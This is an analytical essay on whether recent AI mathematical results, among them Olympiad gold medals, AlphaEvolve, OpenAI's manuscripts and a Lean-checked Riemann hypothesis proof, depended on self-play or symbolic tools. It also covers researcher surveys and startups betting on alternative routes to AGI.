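A year later, language models did better without Lean. An experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each scored 35 points at the 2025 Olympiad, enough for gold, by writing proofs in English within the contest's time limit. OpenAI's model had no tools, code, internet access or Lean, according to a discussion among Lean users in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025). *OpenAI’s gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes Alexander Wei, who worked on the model, describing it as a next-word predictor with "no tools no nothing".

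The problems differed between the two years, so the scores don't measure exactly how much the newer method gained. The 2025 problems allow a fairer comparison, since Harmonic's Aristotle system, which writes its proofs in Lean, was tested on them too and also solved five of the six. A formal language was therefore one way to reach gold-medal standard, but models did not need one while solving the problems.

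Google's and OpenAI's models may still have needed a proof checker in training. Google said it trained its model by reinforcement learning on data that included theorem proving, and gave the model a collection of good solutions and some general advice on Olympiad problems. OpenAI credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation during the contest. Neither company said whether a proof checker supplied any of the rewards.

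### Searching for programs with FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

For some problems, running a program is a better test than reading a proof. DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) searched for large cap sets, which are collections of points, with no three in a line, in a grid with three values per dimension. The card game Set is the four-dimensional version, with 81 cards, and the largest collection without a winning triple has 20.

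FunSearch searched for functions that could guide the choice of points, rather than for the points directly. A language model wrote a short function that gave each point a priority, and an ordinary program used the function to add points one at a time and counted how many fit. FunSearch put the best functions back into the language model's prompt as examples to improve on. In eight dimensions, it found a cap set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

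AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, can revise whole programs this way. One of its discoveries was a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, which also works on larger matrices. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for 4 × 4 matrices. DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems, and it matched the best known solution on about three quarters and improved on it for about a fifth.

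AlphaEvolve is close to what Knoop and Chollet recommended, since a network makes the guesses and exact execution rejects the bad ones. When DeepMind removed parts of the system, results got worse if each attempt started from the original program instead of building on earlier successes, or if only a smaller language model wrote the programs. But the method can't run unless a computer can score every attempt, so these tests don't show whether a model could have made the same discoveries by reasoning in words.

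### OpenAI's discoveries

Better evidence on that question comes from an old problem of Paul Erdős, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. For example, two equilateral triangles with sides of length one that share a side have four corners and five such pairs. For large n, mathematicians believed that square grids were about the best arrangement. An OpenAI model found an infinite family of arrangements that do substantially better. OpenAI reports that this was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

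In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten more problems, each open for at least ten years, with a complete Lean proof of each (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, so Lean's documented role was to check them.

The much larger release of 6 October 2026 consisted of 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI sorted them into 372 groups and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. That is roughly one group for every eleven problems. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that most of the results each came from a single prompt, and the average result took computing equivalent to about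 three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI later withdrew three of the others because of a sign error, the sort of mistake that Lean catches. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises more formal proofs as it obtains them, which suggests that much of the formal work followed the discoveries. The announcement mentions ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but not which tools the model could use or how OpenAI trained it.

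Even where Lean code exists, it may not cover the main result. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. They found that the Lean proof did not match the written one, which is some evidence that the model did not work out its written argument in Lean.

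A similar gap appeared in December, when OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers claim that infinitely many spaces have the same overall shape as a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that one such space would be enough to disprove the conjecture and that, according to a public build report, Lean accepted a proof that one exists.

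The case for self-play starts from the worry that a system trained on human text can't go beyond it. Frontier models now do so regularly, at least in mathematics, as these discoveries show. The models also learn by reinforcement, so this is no evidence that imitation alone would have been enough. But anyone who thinks such discoveries require an opponent has to show that these models had one.

### The Riemann hypothesis

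The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how unevenly prime numbers can be distributed. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, while the standard estimate gives about 78,628, an error of 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error for any number x above 2,657 is less than

√x × ln x / (8π)

which is about 550 for a million. In its original form, the hypothesis says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. Claude had earlier raised the share of zeros known to lie there from 41.6% to 67.2%, and Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a full proof.

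On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted formal statement of the hypothesis, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof, which guards against a bug in Lean's own kernel.

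Nobody could have checked the proof so quickly without Lean, and perhaps nobody could have checked it at all. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. If each page had a chance of only 1 in 100,000 of containing a serious error, the probability that the whole text was sound would be

0.99999^250,000 ≈ 8%

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) also covers a shortened version of the proof from 25 November, with 76,000 lines. At the same number of lines per page, that is about 1,100 pages, and at the same error rate, it would have a 99% chance of being sound.

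Lean's role in finding the proof is much less clear. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account. He writes that, at his direction, he and Claude tried to combine two ideas from a simpler setting, and that he guided them to the right situation for doing so. Then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He gives the example of a step that uses theta lifts, which carry information from one family of highly symmetric functions to another. For a sum over numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, so a sum up to a million would take 1,000 lifts. This idea is in the ordinary language of number theory. Alpöge says that he and Claude "also formalized the arguments", but he doesn't say how often Lean exposed a false start.

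Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, reads the result as support for symbolic AI. He writes that it depended heavily on Lean and on Mathlib, whose two million lines took people years to write, and that fields such as medicine have nothing comparable. He also argues that current AI could not have produced the result without Alpöge, and compares it to Deep Blue's victory at chess, an amazing feat that didn't generalise to much else.

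Marcus is right that checking is far easier in mathematics than in most other work, which matters for anyone inferring general ability from these proofs. But his claim about dependence conflates Lean's role in getting the proof accepted with any role in its discovery. The proof's acceptance clearly depended on Lean, and its discovery may have too, because a model building an argument this long needs some way to avoid resting new steps on false ones. The public record doesn't settle whether it did. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who writes as Persiflage (2026) is similarly unsure how much of Alpöge's success reflects skill in working with AI and how much reflects better models and more computing.

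The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes software and English prose, and most of OpenAI's October results needed no expert guidance.

The table separates what developers have documented about each role from what they have not disclosed.

| Result | Symbolic system in finding the idea | In checking the result | In training |
|---|---|---|---|
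| AlphaGeometry | Yes, the deduction engine | Yes | Yes, the engine produced the examples |
| AlphaProof | Yes, search in Lean | Yes | Yes, Lean supplied the reward |
| AlphaEvolve's discoveries | Yes, running each program | Yes | Undisclosed for the language models inside it |
| OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad model | No | No, people graded the proofs | Undisclosed |
| Erdős's unit distance problem | No program to search proof strategies, other tools undisclosed | People checked it | Not specifically for mathematics, otherwise undisclosed |
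| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Undisclosed | Lean code for about 45% | Undisclosed |
| Riemann hypothesis | Undisclosed | Yes, Lean | Undisclosed |

### Scores with and without code tools

A Python interpreter is a symbolic tool that is easy to remove, and companies often report a model's score on the same test with and without one, which amounts to an ablation at inference time. These are OpenAI's and Google's own figures for models released in 2025, on that year's AIME competition.

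| Model | Without tools | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 88.9% | 98.4% |
| o4-mini | 92.7% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0% | 100% |

Access to Python cut o3's errors by a factor of about seven, partly because a program can sometimes find an answer by brute force instead of mathematical reasoning. To find how many three-digit numbers have digits that add up to 10, a student needs a counting argument, but a program can test all 900 and find 54. OpenAI warned against comparing scores achieved with tools to those of models without them.

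The interpreter helps, but a model can do very well on this test without one. The gap between scores with and without Python shrank as the models improved, from 9.5 points for o3 to 5 for Gemini 3 Pro, though it had to shrink once scores with Python were close to 100%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test across many subjects, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% without tools and 45.8% with them. Those tools included web search, so the difference can't all be due to code.

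Tests like these contain short problems. Tools may matter far more in work that lasts weeks, where one early mistake can ruin everything after it.

### What laboratories disclose about self-play

Researchers can easily test how a finished model performs without a tool. To find out whether the model needed self-play to become good, they would have to train it again without self-play, and outsiders often don't know whether self-play was used. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, say that o1 and its successors learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning. They don't say whether the models set any of their own tasks. This omission is weak evidence either way, since the cards also leave out most other details of training.

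The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero (2025) by having a base model attempt mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71%. R1-Zero had no opponent and did not generate its own problems, so a model can make a large gain in reasoning without either form of self-play.

DeepSeekMath-V2, from November 2025, is closer to self-play in the broad sense, because each of its two models in effect sets the other's tasks. One learns to grade proofs written in ordinary language, starting from examples marked by experts, and the other learns to write proofs that earn high grades. As the writer improves, its proofs contain subtler errors, which make harder training material for the grader. The system reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 Olympiad problems. Its rewards came from the grader and not from Lean, so at Olympiad level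 a formal checker is unnecessary in training as well as during the contest.

Nobody has published the equivalent for research mathematics. A proper experiment would train several copies of one base model, each with the same amount of computing. Some copies would get their rewards from Lean and the others from a grader that reads English. Within each group, some would generate problems to train on, while others would train only on problems written by people. All would then attempt the same unsolved problems, with and without Lean.

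The experiment would be expensive and would need many problems. A model that gets results on one problem in eleven, as OpenAI's did, will succeed on about nine out of 100, give or take three by chance, so a rival that succeeded on twelve might be no better.

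## What researchers expect and where they invest

Nobody has published such an experiment, so the opinions of AI researchers are some of the best evidence about what might be missing. Most researchers who answered a large survey in early 2025 doubted that scaling would produce AGI. Some researchers have started companies to test their ideas, and investors have put billions of dollars into alternatives since the survey.

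### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field. Two thirds worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

The most quoted result is that 76% thought scaling was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI, but accounts differ on what was to be scaled. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* refers to existing AI systems, a forum post by van der Weij to current approaches, and Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* to language models. By early 2025, current approaches included reinforcement learning and written reasoning, so doubting that scaling them will be enough is a stronger position than doubting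 that bigger text predictors will be.

Under either wording, someone can doubt that scaling is enough without thinking that self-play or symbolic reasoning is what's missing. Some respondents may have thought that AI needs a body. Of the 31% of respondents who answered questions about robots and other embodied systems, three quarters agreed that embodiment was important for the future of AI research.

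A separate question was about the minimum percentage of symbolic AI techniques needed to reach human-level reasoning. Of those who answered, 61.8% put it at 50% or more, including 24.8% who put it at 75% or more. The other 38.2% said 25% or less.

Slightly over 55% of respondents chose to answer the questions on reasoning, so the 61.8% is roughly 160 people, or about a third of everyone surveyed. If those who answered were a random sample of AI researchers, the margin of error would be about six points, but they chose the topic themselves, and 79% of them said it was relevant to their own research. People who work on reasoning may know more about what it requires, or they may overrate the methods they use.

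It is also unclear what the percentage measures. AlphaZero uses nearly all of its computing for its neural network, and its tree search is a fairly short piece of code, but it plays chess much worse without the search. One person could call AlphaZero 1% symbolic and another 50% without disagreeing about how it works. The word "techniques" also suggests something designers put in, so a respondent might not have counted variables that a network learned by itself, like those in Llama.

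Other answers suggest that these researchers wanted hybrid systems, not a return to hand-written rules. Only 23.7% thought a process had to use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, and 37.4% thought it had to guarantee correct results. But 76.9% rated combining learning with reasoning as very important. The report lists the extent to which symbolic reasoning will be necessary or sufficient among the open questions.

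### Whether opinion has moved

AAAI published these answers in March 2025, four months before language models reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad without Lean. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came more than a year later. Some respondents may well have changed their minds since. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) says AAAI's next step was a series of video discussions, starting with one on AGI, but a discussion among a few experts can't show how opinion in the field has shifted.

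*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026), said there was "relatively broad consensus" that the current recipe would not reach AGI. That recipe is to train a large network on human data, fine-tune it, freeze its parameters, and then give it time to reason and access to documents and tools. The claim is the judgement of 14 authors, not a poll result, but it suggests that doubts about the recipe were still common.

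Their list of missing ingredients includes much longer or unlimited context, working memory, continual learning and robust decision-making in interactive environments, but not self-play or symbolic reasoning. The recipe they consider insufficient already includes fine-tuning by reinforcement learning and the use of tools such as code interpreters.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is less sure that existing techniques are missing something. Transformer quotes him as saying that they might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", and that there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still needed.

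### Companies that bet on experience

David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is the largest bet on learning without human data. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six “cofounders”*). It was the largest first funding round any European company had received. Silver wants the company to be a place where "the full ambition of the reinforcement learning paradigm can flourish", and he hopes superintelligence will emerge from experience and play. In June Ineffable chose Google Cloud to supply the processors for reinforcement learning "superlearners" (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*).

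Ineffable had no product when it was profiled in 2026 by Transformer, which did not expect one for quite some time. The evidence for its approach is therefore mainly AlphaZero and similar programs. Three of the six cofounders who joined by September had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which did very badly when trained without human games in a small experiment. Ineffable presumably has far more computing power and better methods, but the real world is much harder to explore than StarCraft.

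Oak Lab, founded by Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed, also wants agents to learn from their own experience, but it emphasizes learning that never stops. In Sequoia Capital's interview, Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. The company aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Its proposed solution to catastrophic forgetting builds on a method called continual backprop. Sutton says nobody can build his OaK design yet, so the company is investing in a research programme.

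Neither company's thesis requires an opponent, so either could succeed without strict self-play.

### Companies that bet on symbols or world models

François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded Ndea to pursue program synthesis guided by neural networks, the approach they had defended in their essay. Results from the ARC-AGI contests offer some support for this approach, though the agents that did well by writing programs used large language models to do so.

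Unreasonable Labs, which raised $13.5 million in March 2026, combines language models with symbolic methods to propose scientific hypotheses. Its co-founder, Yuan Cao, compares a language model to a net that gets denser with more data and parameters but always has some holes. Cao thinks people invent new ideas by continually revising a graph of concepts, and that a model with fixed weights can't do this alone.

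The company's first demonstration doesn't settle whether the symbolic part of its system matters. An engineer asked the system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and it proposed a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's reporter and editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced something similar that looked passable to them, though they are not engineers. Scientists had also been publishing papers on butterfly-inspired lattices for decades. To show that the symbolic part matters, the company would have to run its system with and without it on problems with no published solutions.

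Yann LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion for a different approach. Before leaving Meta, he said that scaling language models would not be enough for human-level AI. He proposes a network that predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next, leaving out details such as individual pixels. A second system would use these predictions to choose actions and learn from the results. A robot using one of Meta's models of this kind moved objects it had not seen before.

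LeCun is betting that predicting text gives a model too poor an understanding of the world, and the evidence for that is mixed. A small language model trained only on lists of Othello moves developed an internal representation of the board. Another network learned to predict driving directions in New York City almost perfectly, but its internal map was full of impossible routes. Even if LeCun is right, that wouldn't make self-play or explicit symbols necessary, because his design needs neither.

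### What a valuation can show

A high valuation doesn't mean that investors expect a company to succeed. Suppose they think that a company which built superintelligence first would be worth $500 billion. Ignoring later costs and delays, a valuation of $5 billion makes sense if they put the chance of success at

5/500 = 1%

So investors could value Ineffable at $5 billion while being 99% sure it will fail. They could also back Ineffable, AMI Labs and a conventional laboratory in case one of them works.

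The amounts raised are also a poor measure of which idea is more convincing. Ineffable raised about 80 times as much as Unreasonable Labs, but its founder led the work on AlphaZero, and the company plans to train very large systems from experience, which is expensive. A firm that adds symbolic methods to existing language models can start with much less money.

Even building AGI with one approach would show only that the approach is sufficient, not that it is necessary. If Ineffable built AGI without human data, OpenAI might still build it from text a year later. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs Convergent Research, suggested to the publication Transformer that people's advantage in learning may be limited to what matters in the human world. If so, a machine could be generally intelligent without learning the way people do.

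### DeepMind's four routes beyond AGI

The large laboratories continue to scale, although they are also looking for new methods. OpenAI, for example, hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures. Genewein and colleagues estimate how quickly scaling has been proceeding. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms get about 3 times as much from the same computing. Together these give

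1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

which they round down to a tenfold increase per year in effective computing power. The estimate for each factor is uncertain.

Their main subject is how AI might progress from AGI, which they define as roughly median human intelligence, to superintelligence, which would exceed large organisations of people. They describe four routes:

- Scaling continues. If 1,000 copies of an AGI could run at first and computing kept growing tenfold each year, 100 million could run after five years.
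- Researchers find a new paradigm, such as a different architecture or a way to train mainly by reinforcement learning.
- AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better systems, which speed it up further.
- Many AGIs work together and achieve what none of them could alone, as people do in companies and universities.

The routes can run in parallel. In November, Genewein and colleagues presented the same four in *What comes after AGI?* (2026). None of the four routes depends on self-play, although it could help with several. Genewein and colleagues describe self-play as a way to turn computing power into better training data, which would help if human text ran out. They also list simulations, interaction with users and the results of longer reasoning as ways to do this.

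Symbolic tools also have a supporting role. An AGI might send a calculation to a code interpreter when it needs more precision than a person could manage. But Genewein and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that large neural networks will never be enough. They describe a possible "abstraction barrier", in which systems trained on human concepts can't form new ones from raw data. As a remedy, they suggest shifting to interactive learning and reinforcement learning, which is closer to Silver's position than to Chollet's.

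They also qualify Sutton's *Bitter Lesson*, arguing that brute-force search fails on nearly every realistic problem, including chess, even with more computing power, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently. On this view, scale and better methods complement each other, so the success of scaling doesn't show that today's methods are enough.

The theory behind their report gives some support to both sides. It concerns an ideal agent called AIXI, which considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it combines an ideal predictor with planning, and training a large network to predict text can be seen as a rough approximation of that predictor. This favours scaling with search. A supporter of symbolic reasoning can answer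 that the predictor's hypotheses are programs, which are symbolic. Genewein and colleagues call the theoretical case for the current paradigm neither complete nor conclusive.

### Who says AGI has arrived

People who disagree about whether AGI exists often mean different things by it.

| Who | Position | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google | It arrived with language models | People can ask the system to do an open-ended range of things |
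| Greg Brockman, OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia | It is here (September 2026) | None given |
| Shane Legg, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, Google | It is near (September 2026) | Roughly median human intelligence, in the June report that Legg co-wrote |
| ARC Prize | GPT-6 Astra is meaningful progress, but ARC Prize does not call it AGI | Can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently |
| Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now Institute | The concept is too loose to test scientifically (April 2025) | None accepted |

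Google launched its DeepMind Institute with an essay that begins "As we near AGI". *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) also reports the company as saying that AGI is close. Khlaaf's objection, reported by Fortune (2025), predates the systems now in dispute, but the agreed test she said was missing still does not exist.

Models have proved theorems that no person had proved, but Genewein and colleagues wrote in June that models still had clear weaknesses in continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning. If the standard for AGI is median human intelligence, how much these weaknesses count depends on whether a model must match people in every ability or only in most.

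Many of those making these claims have a financial interest in the answer. OpenAI and Nvidia profit when people believe that current methods work, while Ineffable and Oak Lab depend on investors who think those methods are missing something.

If Brockman and Huang are right about GPT-6 Astra, a full account of its training could refute the claim that AGI requires strict self-play, but OpenAI hasn't published one.
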